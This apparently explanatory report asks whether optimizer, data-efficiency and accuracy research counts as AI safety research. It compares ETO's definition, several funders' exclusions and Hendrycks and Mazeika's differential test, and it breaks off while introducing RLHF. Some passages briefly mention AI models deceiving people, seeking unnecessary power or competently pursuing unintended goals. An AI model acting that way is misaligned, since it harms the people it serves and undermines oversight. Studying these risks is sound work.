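# Do general improvements to AI training count as safety research?

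## Optimizers, data efficiency, capability and robustness explained

AI safety research is, roughly, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm. Much machine learning research instead aims to make models more accurate or cheaper to train. The two overlap because in many settings a system that makes fewer mistakes also does less damage. Anyone who counts safety papers or awards safety grants has to decide whether that overlap is enough to classify ordinary training improvements as safety research.

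A typical case is a paper on a faster optimizer. An optimizer is the rule that adjusts a model's parameters (the numbers inside it) during training. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (Essential AI, 2025) compared Muon, a recent optimizer, with AdamW, the usual choice for language models. For models with one, two and four billion parameters, AdamW needed about 2 billion more tokens of text (words or pieces of words) than Muon to reach the same level of error. According to *MONA* (2026), which proposes a refinement of Muon, the developers of Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 have since used Muon to train trillion-parameter models.

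Essential AI's paper reports token counts, batch sizes and training times, which don't help much in deciding whether it counts as AI safety research. Some papers of this sort discuss harm, but briefly. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026), a paper on getting more out of scarce data, has a three-sentence impact statement that attributes most of the possible harms to language modelling research in general.

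In this report, *general performance research* means work whose main result is higher accuracy on ordinary tasks, or the same accuracy with less compute, data or time. *Safety-targeted research* means work whose main result is a reduction in a specified failure or harm of AI systems. Essential AI's paper is general performance research. The dispute is over whether such work also belongs to AI safety.

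### What an optimizer does

At the start of training, a model gets nearly everything wrong. A formula called the loss turns its errors on the training examples into a single number, which is higher when the errors are worse. The gradient is the slope of the loss, meaning how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. The optimizer uses the gradient to move the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times.

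Plain gradient descent multiplies the gradient of the loss by a step size and subtracts the result from the parameter. For example, with one parameter w, the loss (w − 3)² is zero at w = 3 and has gradient 2(w − 3). If w starts at 0 and the step size is 0.1, the first gradient is −6, so w moves to 0.6. The gradient there is −4.8, so w moves to 1.08.

Momentum is an old and popular variant, which the online explainer *Why Momentum Really Works* describes as gradient descent with a short-term memory. It keeps a running sum z of past gradients, shrinks that sum a little at each step, adds the new gradient, and moves w by the step size times z:

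z ← 0.9z + gradient

w ← w − 0.1z

The first step is the same as before, because there are no earlier gradients to add. On the second step, z is 0.9 × (−6) − 4.8 = −10.2, and w increases to 1.62.

| Step | w, plain gradient descent | Loss | w, momentum of 0.9 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9.00 | 0 | 9.00 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 5.76 | 0.60 | 5.76 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 3.69 | 1.62 | 1.90 |
| 3 | 1.46 | 2.36 | 2.81 | 0.03 |
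| 4 | 1.77 | 1.51 | 3.93 | 0.86 |

By the fourth step momentum has overshot, and it will swing back and forth around 3 for a while. On a problem this simple, momentum is slower in the long run, because plain descent closes a fifth of the remaining distance at every step, while the swings shrink by only about 5% a step. Momentum helps when the loss is steep in some directions and nearly flat in others, as it usually is in a real network. If the steepest direction curves a hundred times as sharply as the flattest, well-tuned plain descent removes about 2% of the remaining error per step and well-tuned momentum removes about 18%.

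Both rules move w toward 3 because the loss is lowest there, and neither formula contains a term for harm. Developers who want a model to avoid some harm have to account for it in the loss or the training examples. A faster optimizer will then reach their target sooner, whether or not they chose it well.

The toy example is misleading in one respect, because it has only one minimum. A large network has many settings with similarly low loss, and two optimizers can end up at different ones. Muon and AdamW compute their updates differently. AdamW adapts the step size for each parameter separately. Muon treats the gradients for a whole layer as a matrix, averages them over time as momentum does, and then adjusts the result so that the update is about equally strong in every direction. (In symbols, it replaces a matrix UΣVᵀ with approximately UVᵀ.) So a new optimizer might change what a model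 learns as well as how fast it learns.

### Accuracy, compute efficiency and data efficiency

"Better training" can mean several things, and a method can deliver one of them while making another worse.

Accuracy is the share of answers a model gets right on held-out data, meaning examples that come from the same source as the training data but were not used in training. For language models, researchers more often report the loss on held-out text for the same purpose. Testing on held-out data shows whether a model has only memorised its training set, but not how well it would do on data from other sources. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues, 2026) reports that small image classifiers trained with Muon were 6.76 percentage points more accurate on held-out test images than classifiers trained with AdamW on the same 45,000 images.

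Improving compute efficiency means reaching the same performance with less computation. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) express the gain as a multiplier f, where a new method needs only C/f computation to match an old method that needs C. They set out to explain an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they swapped individual components in and out of a small model, most changes, including the choice of optimizer, improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. They extrapolate that two larger changes account for 88% of the gain they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale: the move from an older architecture, the LSTM, to the transformer, and a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of data it trains on.

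Researchers disagree about how much a new optimizer speeds up training. *MONA* repeats a finding that Muon is about twice as efficient as AdamW. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared ten optimizers after tuning all of them carefully. The fastest optimizer's speedup over AdamW fell from 1.4 times in models with 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1 times in models with 1.2 billion. Papers that promote a new optimizer might tune the baseline less carefully, so the smaller numbers deserve some weight. If they are right, any safety benefit from one new optimizer has to come from a fairly small improvement, though this may not be true of a new architecture.

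Data efficiency is how little training data a method needs to reach a given accuracy, and improving it can conflict with compute efficiency. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) limited themselves to 200 million tokens of text but set no limit on computation. They penalised large parameter values up to 30 times more heavily than usual, to keep oversized models from memorising the text, and averaged the predictions of many separately trained models. They estimate that, as the models grow in size and number, the method's performance approaches a limit that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match. They justify using so much computation on the grounds that the computation used for pre-training grows about fourfold a year, while the supply of web text grows by about 3%.

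Which gain is worth having therefore depends on what is scarce, a point that *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) makes with the help of an older result: repeating the same text up to four times is nearly as good as having new text, and after that the returns fall off quickly. The results of Akhtar and colleagues split along similar lines. With equal data, Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 of their paired comparisons. With equal training time, AdamW came out 3 to 7% ahead on language, because Muon's extra matrix arithmetic ate up more than half of the running time. (Their models were tiny and their code unoptimised, and they warn against carrying the timing result over to large systems.)

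All of these gains can improve general capabilities, meaning how well a model does across ordinary tasks such as reasoning, knowledge and planning. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, the models with lower held-out loss also did better on standard question-answering tests, by 9% on average for the best of them. But a developer can also use an efficiency gain to train the same model for less money, rather than a better one on the same budget.

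### Robustness

Robustness means continuing to perform well and behave as intended under unusual inputs, changed conditions or deliberate attack. The main distinction in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) is between failures someone causes deliberately and accidental failures, which take at least two forms.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. For example, a model that reads chest X-rays may learn to associate a disease with an irrelevant marking that one hospital puts on its images. The model can then miss the disease at a hospital that doesn't use the marking. Jarvis (2026), in *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, reports that an MIT team looking for such failures found that some of the best models at one hospital were the worst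 on up to 75% of patients at another. The average score at the second hospital still looked good, which hid the problem.

Rare events occur within the setting the developers had in mind, but so seldom that the training data may contain few examples of them. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes two recalls that the robotaxi company Waymo issued in November 2026. One concerned cars that, in what the company called unusual circumstances, could enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. The other followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic by hand. The car had followed the officer's directions, and then something briefly blocked the officer from view.

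In a deliberate attack, someone picks the input to make the system fail. Toner and Acharya give the example of small, harmless-looking stickers that lead a model to mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. They also describe an early experiment in which researchers changed a photograph of a school bus so slightly that no person would notice, and an image classifier confidently labelled it an ostrich. Accuracy on ordinary inputs may protect less against attacks than against accidents, because an attacker searches for inputs that still fail. A model that errs on one ordinary picture in a thousand may err on nearly every picture the attacker chooses.

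### The argument from accuracy to safety

The best-known explicit answer to the filing question comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks AI research: an article on a new variant of gradient descent "probably wouldn't count" as AI safety research, although accuracy has some bearing on robustness. Spelled out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Better training methods raise accuracy.
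2. Higher accuracy contributes to robustness.
3. Robustness is part of AI safety.
4. So better training methods do contribute to safety, but only indirectly, by way of accuracy and robustness.

This doesn't yet get to ETO's verdict. For that one has to add that an indirect contribution is not enough.

The claim that better training raises accuracy mostly holds, but a method that only saves computation raises accuracy only if somebody uses the saving to train a better model. There is also near agreement that robustness is part of safety. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) credits the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with giving the field its technical agenda, which listed robustness to distribution shift as one of five problems. There is less agreement about whether robustness to attacks belongs to safety. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025)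 ties safety to environments without an adversary, and on that view the stickers on the stop sign are a security problem.

One serious disagreement is about how strongly accuracy contributes to robustness. This is an empirical question, and the evidence is mixed. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) reports a robustness advantage for Muon, the newer optimizer. Akhtar and colleagues also trained classifiers on an imbalanced set of images, with 450 examples of the most common category and 4 of the rarest. Muon raised accuracy by 7.39 points overall but by only 2.08 points on the rare categories. The MIT team found chest X-ray models that improved overall but got worse for patients with an enlarged heart.

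The other disagreement, which no experiment will settle, is about whether an indirect contribution to safety is enough for work to count as safety research. Faster chips and cleaner data also make models more accurate, so if any indirect contribution is enough, it is hard to see what part of machine learning would not count. But a strict rule could exclude a training method that turned out to prevent more failures than most of the research that qualifies. The two disagreements are independent, since someone could think that accuracy greatly improves robustness and still refuse to call an optimizer paper safety research.

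ETO says there is no widely accepted standard for what counts as AI safety research, and Toner and Acharya call AI safety "a fuzzy catch-all". When they searched the literature for robustness research, they had to leave out the keyword "distributional shift" because researchers use it throughout machine learning. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that the boundaries still matter because they affect which research gets priority and whose concerns institutions hear. Choosing a different definition can also considerably change the number of papers counted as safety research or the reach of a grant programme.

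## The case for excluding general improvements

To decide what to count in its published statistics on AI safety research, ETO wrote a definition with analysts at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. It revised the definition over several rounds as the analysts used it to label articles. A classifier based on their labels now counts the articles. By ETO's definition, work counts as AI safety research if it is "focused on" making AI systems carry out their intended functions well, and with as few harmful side effects as possible, under "real-world conditions".

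### What ETO's definition requires

Developers rarely write down everything they intend a system to do or avoid, so ETO assumes, unless there is evidence to the contrary, that nobody intends an AI system to do things a reasonable third party would condemn. The designers of a self-driving car don't intend it to kill people, and the designers of a credit-scoring system don't intend it to discriminate illegally by race. A credit model that predicts defaults very accurately still fails to perform its intended function if it discriminates in this way.

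ETO defines side effects as the direct and proximate results of what a deployed system does, not remote consequences for society. An article on how widespread AI use might eventually destabilise some types of government wouldn't count.

The phrase "real-world conditions" is central to the definition because laboratory results may not predict results in use. In use, the data may differ from the training data, the application may demand a different kind of performance, and someone may feed the system malicious inputs. For example, the chest X-ray models did well at one hospital and badly at another.

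The first words that exclude a paper on a better optimizer are "focused on", which ETO explains with two requirements. Safety has to be the article's main subject, so a short impact assessment in a paper about something else isn't enough. The subject matter also has to be "directly and proximately related" to making deployed systems work as intended without much harm. Together, these requirements are called the *directness test* below.

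ETO applies this test when it excludes new variants of gradient descent from safety research. Despite its concession about robustness, ETO also excludes any article about making AI systems in general more accurate or efficient, including one on an architecture that needs less training data.

It gives a parallel case from ethics but doesn't argue for the verdict at length. Suppose a philosopher writes an article arguing that utilitarianism, which judges actions by the well-being they produce, is a better theory than deontology, which judges them by duties and rules, and that AI developers should therefore prefer it. ETO probably wouldn't count the article as safety research, although a developer might someday build its conclusions into a system's notion of fairness. It probably would count an article on methods for making AI systems follow utilitarian values, or on specific ways they might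 violate those values.

Both ethics papers have some bearing on what a deployed system does, but the one that counts identifies something a system could do wrong, or a way to stop it. A typical optimizer paper does neither. The analogy is imperfect, though, because an optimizer affects every model that developers train with it, while a philosophical argument has no effect on any system until an engineer works out how to implement it. If "directly" meant only that few steps separate the research from its effects, the optimizer paper would have a better claim than the philosophy paper. ETO's decisions make more sense if "directly" refers to subject matter, so that a paper counts if it is about a failure or harm, but not if it is about something else that happens to influence one.

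On that reading, a paper about optimizers can still count as safety research. The counterpart of the second ethics paper would be a study of whether some optimizers make models more likely to fail when conditions change. The paper reporting that Muon learns more robust features than Adam is close to this.

ETO also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that articles which stress gains on benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) as critical evidence of their value are less likely to be safety research. This is a sensible first guess, because most general performance papers make their case that way. But the rule can only be a hint, as ETO's wording reflects, because safety researchers use benchmarks too. For example, ETO lists corrupted input data among its safety topics, and someone who makes image classifiers cope better with blurred or noisy pictures will probably report a higher score on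 a standard test.

### The National Science Foundation's call of 2023

A funder has to say in advance what it won't pay for. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) did so in terms close to ETO's in its 2023 call for research proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*. NSF ran the call with the philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. The three funders planned to spend $20 million over two years, on grants of up to $1.5 million each. The partners could observe the reviews, but NSF chose which proposals to fund.

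NSF ruled out proposals that would increase safety "primarily as a downstream effect" of better results on ordinary measures, such as accuracy on standard tasks. In doing so, it accepted that better accuracy can make systems safer. Because the rule says "primarily", a project that improves accuracy along the way could still qualify.

NSF explained its reasoning more fully than ETO does. Developers usually test a model on a fixed set of examples, and a good score on those gives only limited assurance about how the model will behave in unprecedented conditions in a high-stakes setting. NSF was also concerned about failures that are easy to overlook, such as a model expressing unjustified confidence about inputs unlike any in its training data, or competently pursuing an objective that nobody intended. Higher accuracy wouldn't obviously help with a wrong objective, since a better model might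 pursue it more effectively.

Applicants had to do quite a lot to show that their work was about safety:

- state in plain English what safety meant for the whole system, in a form precise enough to prove mathematically or test empirically
- explain why those safety properties were critical to the system
- identify the assumptions about the environment under which the properties would hold
- provide a technique for establishing how far the system had the properties
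- validate that technique through rigorous simulation, prototyping and integration with actual systems

Even without the explicit exclusion, these conditions would have kept out most optimizer research. Muon's developers could show that a model reaches a given loss with fewer tokens, but they would have had trouble naming a safety property that the model gains or the conditions under which that property holds.

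In the first year, NSF awarded $10.9 million to 11 projects. A team at the University of Virginia proposed to generate rare but realistic traffic scenarios that might cause self-driving software to fail, then improve the software so the failures don't recur. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison set out to design algorithms that detect data outside the normal range, to protect systems in unpredictable environments.

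The award to the University of Pennsylvania and the University of California, Berkeley is the most relevant here because part of the project is about data efficiency. *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, 2023) describes the plans of the Pennsylvania engineers Nikolai Matni and George Pappas. Matni gives the example of a four-legged robot that spends most of its time walking on flat ground. Nearly all of the data it collects there is uninformative, but if it slips on a patch of oil, it could learn a lot from the data about how not to slip again. Matni calls this "safety rich data". The team wants a quantitative theory of which data matters most for safety, and a way to work out how much of it a system needs.

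ETO's less data-hungry architecture would also get more out of less data. The difference is the researchers' goal, which is higher accuracy in general in one case and fewer falls in the other. So neither NSF's rule nor ETO's has to exclude a whole technical field such as data efficiency or optimization.

### Funding calls since 2025

The closest match to NSF's exclusion is in a 2026 joint call, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*. The Cooperative AI Foundation and partners including Schmidt Sciences and Google DeepMind offered grants of up to $1 million for research on the risks of many AI agents interacting. The foundation's *Out-of-Scope Topics* excludes projects that mainly improve performance on some task and treat safety as "secondary or post hoc". The exclusion applies "regardless of framing", evidently because applicants for safety money have an incentive to attach a few paragraphs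 about safety to a performance project.

They had a second reason to turn such projects down. The call is for work that markets wouldn't otherwise pay for, and the reviewers consider whether commercial interests are likely to solve the problem anyway. AI companies have a strong incentive to pay for faster training. That is a good reason for a charity to spend its money elsewhere, but it is irrelevant to whether optimizer research is safety research, since companies pay for safety research too.

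Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered roughly $40 million across 21 research areas and had no general exclusion for performance work. The detailed guide to those areas, *TAIS RFP* (2025), has a narrower restriction. For research on inputs that make language models misbehave, the funder wanted cases in which a model competently pursues an undesirable goal rather than merely hallucinating, misunderstanding or making a mistake, because it expected "incompetent failures to resolve over time" as developers make their models more capable.

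Open Philanthropy's argument differs from ETO's and is in some ways better. The organization accepts that general improvements prevent many failures, and concludes that safety researchers should work on the failures that will remain. This depends on the prediction that mistakes in rare situations won't persist as models improve. If they do, research on them deserves more attention than the guide gives it. In the same call, Open Philanthropy invited proposals for new architectures that make a model's reasoning easier for people to follow, even if they couldn't compete with mainstream models on performance.

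The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) took a more open approach with its Alignment Project, a fund launched in 2025. AISI's *Our priority research areas* defines the fund's scope by two challenges: preventing AI systems from endangering collective security even when they try to, and designing systems that don't try to. It invites proposals from anyone who sees a connection between their research and these challenges. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* encourages researchers who are unsure whether their work is in scope to apply and let the institute decide. Neither document excludes performance research.

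In its first round, the fund supported at least one project that is hard to classify. According to UK AISI, the researchers will test a method called ECD, including whether changing a transformer's attention blocks (the parts that relate the words of a text to one another) can speed up training and improve performance. On its own, this would be much like ETO's example of a new gradient descent variant. But the researchers will also examine whether they can steer training toward aligned solutions and away from simpler, misaligned ones. Under the directness test, the project counts as safety research if this steering is its main subject, but not if it is a hoped-for extra.

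Other recent funders come down at various points in between:

- Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) excludes generic tests of capability that have no clear link to safety, but it asks how architecture and optimization shape what a model learns. Applicants to Schmidt Sciences need a "plausible argument" that their work will meaningfully reduce risks from frontier AI, which is a much lower bar than NSF's validated safety property.
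- The AI company Thinking Machines offered up to $50,000 in computing credits per grant, according to Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants*. One of the criteria in Thinking Machines' *Safety Research Grants* is "how directly" a proposal addresses important problems in model safety, so directness is a matter of degree.
- The Foresight Institute, which gives about $5 million a year in AI safety grants, has asked for open-source agents that automate parts of scientific research in any field. Such tools are useful for safety research but equally useful for making models more capable.

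Some of this variety has a practical explanation. ETO tells its annotators to leave an article out if its subject is unclear, while AISI tells researchers to apply if they are uncertain. AISI reads every proposal and can still say no, so a vague boundary only means it has more to read. ETO applies its definition by machine to a large body of literature, and nobody checks each result.

The exclusions are also weaker evidence about the meaning of "safety research" than they might seem, because funders exclude topics for many reasons. NSF's 2023 call left out research on defending systems against attackers, which ETO counts as safety research. Three years later, NSF's *AI Forge*, a joint programme with the US defence research agency DARPA, made adversarial robustness one of its three main topics. The Cooperative AI Foundation's call excludes research on the alignment of individual agents, which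 is central to AI safety. The calls support ETO's view only to the extent that the funders' reasons concern safety, which is true of NSF's point about fixed test sets but not of the Cooperative AI Foundation's point about markets.

### Accuracy as part of the intended function

An obvious problem for ETO is that its own definition seems to include improvements in accuracy. The intended function of a tumour detector is to find tumours, and a more accurate detector does this more effectively. It also causes less harm, since a missed tumour can kill the patient. The requirement about real-world conditions excludes gains that disappear outside the laboratory, but many gains persist. Only the words "focused on" can exclude those. Anyone who rejects the directness test could therefore use the rest of the definition to argue that better training methods are safety research.

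ETO's example of excluded work is about the accuracy or efficiency of AI systems *in general*, so the exclusion doesn't cover a paper on accuracy in a specified dangerous situation, such as a self-driving car's ability to recognise an officer directing traffic. A paper on a better tumour detector and its trial in twenty hospitals is harder to classify. ETO lists testing in deployment environments as a safety topic, so the answer probably depends on whether the paper is mainly about the detector or the trial.

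Generalization is harder to classify because ETO lists it as a safety topic, under robustness, but in machine learning the word often just means accuracy on held-out data. Kim and colleagues' work on training with limited text studies generalization in this sense, so it seems to belong on ETO's list. But its main result is that a model can perform adequately with less data, so it also matches ETO's example of what to leave out.

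Reading "generalization" narrowly reconciles the two. ETO lists it alongside adversarial inputs, distribution shift and noisy data, and its definition centers on the gap between the laboratory and the world, so the word most likely means performing well on data that differs from the training data in some important way. NSF avoided the ambiguity by writing "safe generalization in unseen domains". ETO could add a similar phrase, but until it does, careful annotators could reasonably disagree about the paper by Kim and colleagues.

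### The objection from systems safety

A deeper objection is that the directness test rests on a mistaken idea of how accidents happen. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) draws on systems safety, the branch of engineering that studies accidents in complex organisations such as chemical plants. Older methods of analysis look for a root cause that starts a chain of events ending in failure. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that these methods capture only linear causes and miss feedback loops, multiple causes, and effects that emerge from the system as a whole. If researchers have to show a direct link between their work and a particular failure, work on indirect causes will be left out even where those causes matter most.

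Suppose an operator ignores an alarm and an accident follows. The operator may have ignored it because the monitoring software had produced hundreds of false alarms that month. Perhaps nobody fixed the software because the company, racing a competitor, had kept its safety team too small. Every ignored alarm also delays a repair, which leads to more alarms. It would be arbitrary to single out one of these facts as the cause. Hendrycks and Mazeika list many such diffuse factors, including safety culture, the cost of safety features, the resources of safety teams, competitive pressure and regulation.

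ETO's definition covers a fair amount of this. Its list of safety topics includes governance, training for users and developers, good development practices and human-computer interaction. But the objection does apply to policy research, which ETO says is less likely to qualify because it generally aims to shape other people's incentives instead of dealing with how to develop and deploy safe systems. Hendrycks and Mazeika include both incentives and regulation in their list of factors. A study of why competing companies skip safety tests might help prevent more accidents than a study of any single technical failure, and ETO's annotators would probably have to leave it out.

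The objection gives much weaker support for counting optimizer papers as safety research. Research on alarm fatigue is about accidents, though it influences safety indirectly, through the habits of tired operators. An optimizer may be used in deployed systems within months, but the research behind it is about the speed of training. Hendrycks and Mazeika show that indirect influences on safety can be very important, but it doesn't follow that all research with such an influence is about safety.

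If an advance counted as safety research whenever it changed the cost of some safety feature or the pressure on some company, the category would exclude almost nothing, since nearly any advance in machine learning does one or the other. The label would also reveal little about whether the work makes anyone safer, because the same advance can both help and harm safety. Cheaper training lowers the cost of any safety measure that requires extra training, but it may also allow a competitor to release a model sooner, which adds to the pressure to cut corners.

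This reply shows that there has to be a boundary somewhere, but not that ETO has put it in the right place. Hendrycks and Mazeika themselves don't want to count everything that improves safety as safety research. They point out that pre-training, in which a model learns from a large body of general data before it learns a specific task, has improved robustness as well as accuracy. But they think that a more intelligent model could do more damage, and that other researchers already give general capabilities plenty of attention. They want safety researchers to show that a method improves safety by more than its gain in capability alone would.

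## The case for a comparative test

The directness test classifies a paper as safety research based on its subject. Hendrycks and Mazeika propose a rule, called the *differential test* below, based on the paper's effect on safety beyond what the gain in capability would have brought anyway. A new optimizer will normally fail both tests, but for different reasons, and the tests give different results for a fair amount of other work.

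### Why a more capable model may not be a safer one

A more intelligent model can avoid mistakes more easily, but it can also do more damage, either on its own or when someone malicious directs it. Hendrycks and Mazeika compare this to the old distinction between intellectual and moral virtues, since someone can be knowledgeable, quick-witted and rigorous without being honest or kind. The online textbook page *Safety and General Capabilities* gives the example of language models, which get better at avoiding harmful answers as they become more capable but may also get better at deceiving people.

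Hendrycks and Mazeika conclude that general capabilities have a mixed effect on safety, which makes a rising safety score harder to interpret. They illustrate this with a chart of capabilities against a safety metric. Starting from model A, a researcher could build model B, which scores higher on safety and the same on capabilities, or model C, which scores higher on both. Model B is clearly an improvement, but it is harder to tell whether model C is, because it is also more intelligent and the safety metric may not capture all the effects of that. They call this side effect, the increase in capabilities, a *capabilities externality*.

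Hendrycks and Mazeika trace the idea of improving safety "differentially" to *Existential Risks* (2002), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom was writing about technology in general, including nanotechnology and engineered pandemics. The principle, differential technological development, is to speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. A vaccine, for example, does more good if it arrives before the engineered virus. Hendrycks and Mazeika adopt only the protective half of this principle and don't ask anyone to slow down capabilities research. They think a "safety vs. capabilities" framing would be counterproductive.

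It is often hard to advance capabilities without also advancing safety. Pre-training can improve robustness and the detection of unusual inputs as well as accuracy and data efficiency, and so can self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from unlabelled data. Hendrycks and Mazeika conjecture that an agent with a better model of the world would cause fewer unintended consequences, and that one that plans further ahead might avoid irreversible actions.

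Work on safety can also advance capabilities. For example, Hendrycks and Mazeika break truthfulness down into accuracy, calibration (being as confident as one's record justifies) and honesty. Better accuracy is a gain in general capabilities, so they advise safety researchers to work on the other two. In the companion posts, Pragmatic AI Safety, Hendrycks defines honest models as ones that only output what they hold to be true, so an honest model can still be wrong about a great deal. Even research on honesty might advance capabilities, since a lie detector could uncover hidden knowledge that developers then use to improve the model. On the other hand, training agents to avoid gaining unnecessary power would probably make them less capable. Hendrycks thinks this could seriously hinder the adoption of such training, especially by armed forces.

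### Measuring the gain over the trend

Hendrycks and Mazeika advise researchers to measure how their method affects both a safety metric and a metric that tracks general capabilities. The safety metric could be accuracy on images that an attacker has altered. The capabilities metric could be scores in Atari games or accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

They demonstrate this with anomaly detection, the task of noticing that an input is unlike the training data. Across a range of models, those with higher ImageNet accuracy were generally better at detecting anomalies. A method that only improved accuracy moved a model along this trend, so the model was no safer than expected for its accuracy. But a method could also move a model above the trend by improving detection without much change in accuracy. Hendrycks has pointed out elsewhere that if the trend continued,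 even a perfectly accurate model would reach only about 88% on anomaly detection, on a measure where guessing gets 50%.

The plot partly supports the argument that improving accuracy improves safety, because accuracy and a safety metric rose together, and Hendrycks and Mazeika don't dispute that.

An invented example shows how the test works. Suppose that past models follow the trend

safety = 20 + 0.5 × capability

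and that the starting model scores 60 on capability and 50 on safety, which puts it exactly on the trend. One team trains it with a new optimizer, another adds an anomaly detector, and a third uses a new training recipe that includes examples of dangerous situations.

| Version | Capability | Safety | Safety predicted by trend | Gain over trend | Safety ÷ capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0.83 |
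| New optimizer | 70 | 55 | 55 | 0 | 0.79 |
| Anomaly detector | 60 | 58 | 50 | 8 | 0.97 |
| New recipe | 70 | 60 | 55 | 5 | 0.86 |

The optimizer makes the model 5 points safer, but the trend predicts a safety score of 55 for any model with a capability of 70, so the gain over the trend is zero. The detector gains 8 points. The recipe produces the safest model in the table, but the extra capability accounts for half of its 10-point improvement.

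A company that had to release one of these models would probably choose the one made with the new recipe, which has the highest safety score and ties for the highest capability. The differential test, however, ranks the detector first. That makes sense if models with a capability of 70 will be built anyway, because the detector could then raise their safety from 55 to 63. But this assumes that the detector works as well on a more capable model as it did on the original, which the researchers would have to check.

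Hendrycks and Mazeika also speak of improving a "safety-capabilities ratio", but they add "so to speak", and taking the phrase literally would be a mistake. In the table, the ratio of the safety score to the capability score falls from 0.83 to 0.79 with the optimizer, which looks like a worse balance even though the model stayed on the trend. The ratio falls because the trend starts at a safety score of 20, not zero. Along the trend, the ratio equals 0.5 + 20/capability, which gets smaller as capability increases.

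The starting point of the safety scale depends on how someone chose to score safety. Suppose a model could get 30 of its safety points by guessing, and the researchers subtract those 30 points from every score. The starting model's ratio becomes 20/60, or 0.33, and the optimizer's becomes 25/70, or 0.36. The ratio now rises, although the models are the same. The gain over the trend is still zero, because the subtraction lowers the trend by 30 points too. Gain over the trend is therefore the better measure, and Hendrycks and Mazeika's ImageNet plot shows it.

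The comparative test has its own problems. Researchers have to decide which past models define the trend, and if those models are widely scattered, a gain of 5 points may be noise. Safety metrics also differ in how closely they follow capability, as Richard Ren and colleagues later found when they compared many of them. And the test only works for methods with measurable effects, so it can't assess a proof that certain agents tend to seek power, although Hendrycks and Mazeika consider such work valuable.

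Still, the differential test can admit work that the directness test excludes. If models trained with Muon were more robust than equally accurate models trained with AdamW, they would be above the trend, and a paper introducing such an optimizer might pass the differential test even if it was almost entirely about speed. The differential test can also exclude work that ETO would probably count as safety research, such as a paper on helping classifiers handle blurred pictures, if the method worked only by making the classifiers better at everything.

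### The questionnaire for authors

Hendrycks and Mazeika turned their advice into a 15-item questionnaire that researchers can attach to their papers. The first eight questions are mainly about how the work might reduce existential risks, meaning risks that could permanently curtail humanity's potential. Most of the others are about the balance between safety and capabilities. Researchers have to explain how their work improves safety more than general capabilities, and name a way it could speed up capabilities or the onset of existential risks.

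One question lists 19 general goals, including efficiency, scalability and optimization, and authors tick a box if their work facilitates progress on any of them. Researchers who develop a faster optimizer or an architecture that needs less data would have to tick it. Another box is for work that advances safety along with, or as a consequence of, advancing other capabilities. That closely matches the argument from accuracy to safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika treat a tick in this second box as possible evidence against the work, but they don't treat any single answer as decisive.

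Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in the questionnaire for five existing papers. One introduced a form of adversarial training, which makes a model robust by training it on inputs altered to fool it. This lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs and makes training considerably more expensive, so the paper does well on the questions about externalities. But they also ticked the box for methods that trade off strongly against capabilities or economic usefulness, which is a drawback because competitive pressure may keep companies from using such methods. The questionnaire therefore favours methods that leave capabilities roughly unchanged.

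The answers also depend on judgement. The experiments for another of the five papers, on moral behaviour in text adventure games, involved making a popular software library generate text from the language model GPT-2 more efficiently. Hendrycks and Mazeika acknowledged this as a contribution to capabilities but left the box for general goals unticked, because it was a small part of the work and other tools already offered similar speedups.

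Other researchers have since used the questionnaire for their own work. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) looked for contradictions in the outputs of models whose individual answers people can't easily verify. For example, the chess program Leela sometimes gave very different evaluations of a position and its mirror image, although the chances of winning are the same. Asked how the work improved safety more than capabilities, the researchers answered, "We intentionally remove all AI capabilities ideas from the paper." They left the box for general goals empty.

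That answer covers only the paper's contents, not what people might do with it. Fluri and colleagues conceded that future attempts to make models pass their checks could improve capabilities. Their results suggest that improving capabilities also helps models pass the checks. When they let Leela search eight times as many positions, the number of inconsistencies fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6. So a developer could report better consistency after making a model stronger in general, and only a comparison with equally strong models would show whether consistency had improved beyond that.

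### Learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the hardest case for the differential test. Researchers developed it as alignment work, to train models toward goals nobody can write down precisely, and it then became central to commercial chatbots.

In RLHF, people compare pairs of outputs and pick the one they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, and then train the main model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. A common assumption is that a person prefers output 1 to output 2 with probability

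exp(βr₁) / (exp(βr₁) + exp(βr₂))

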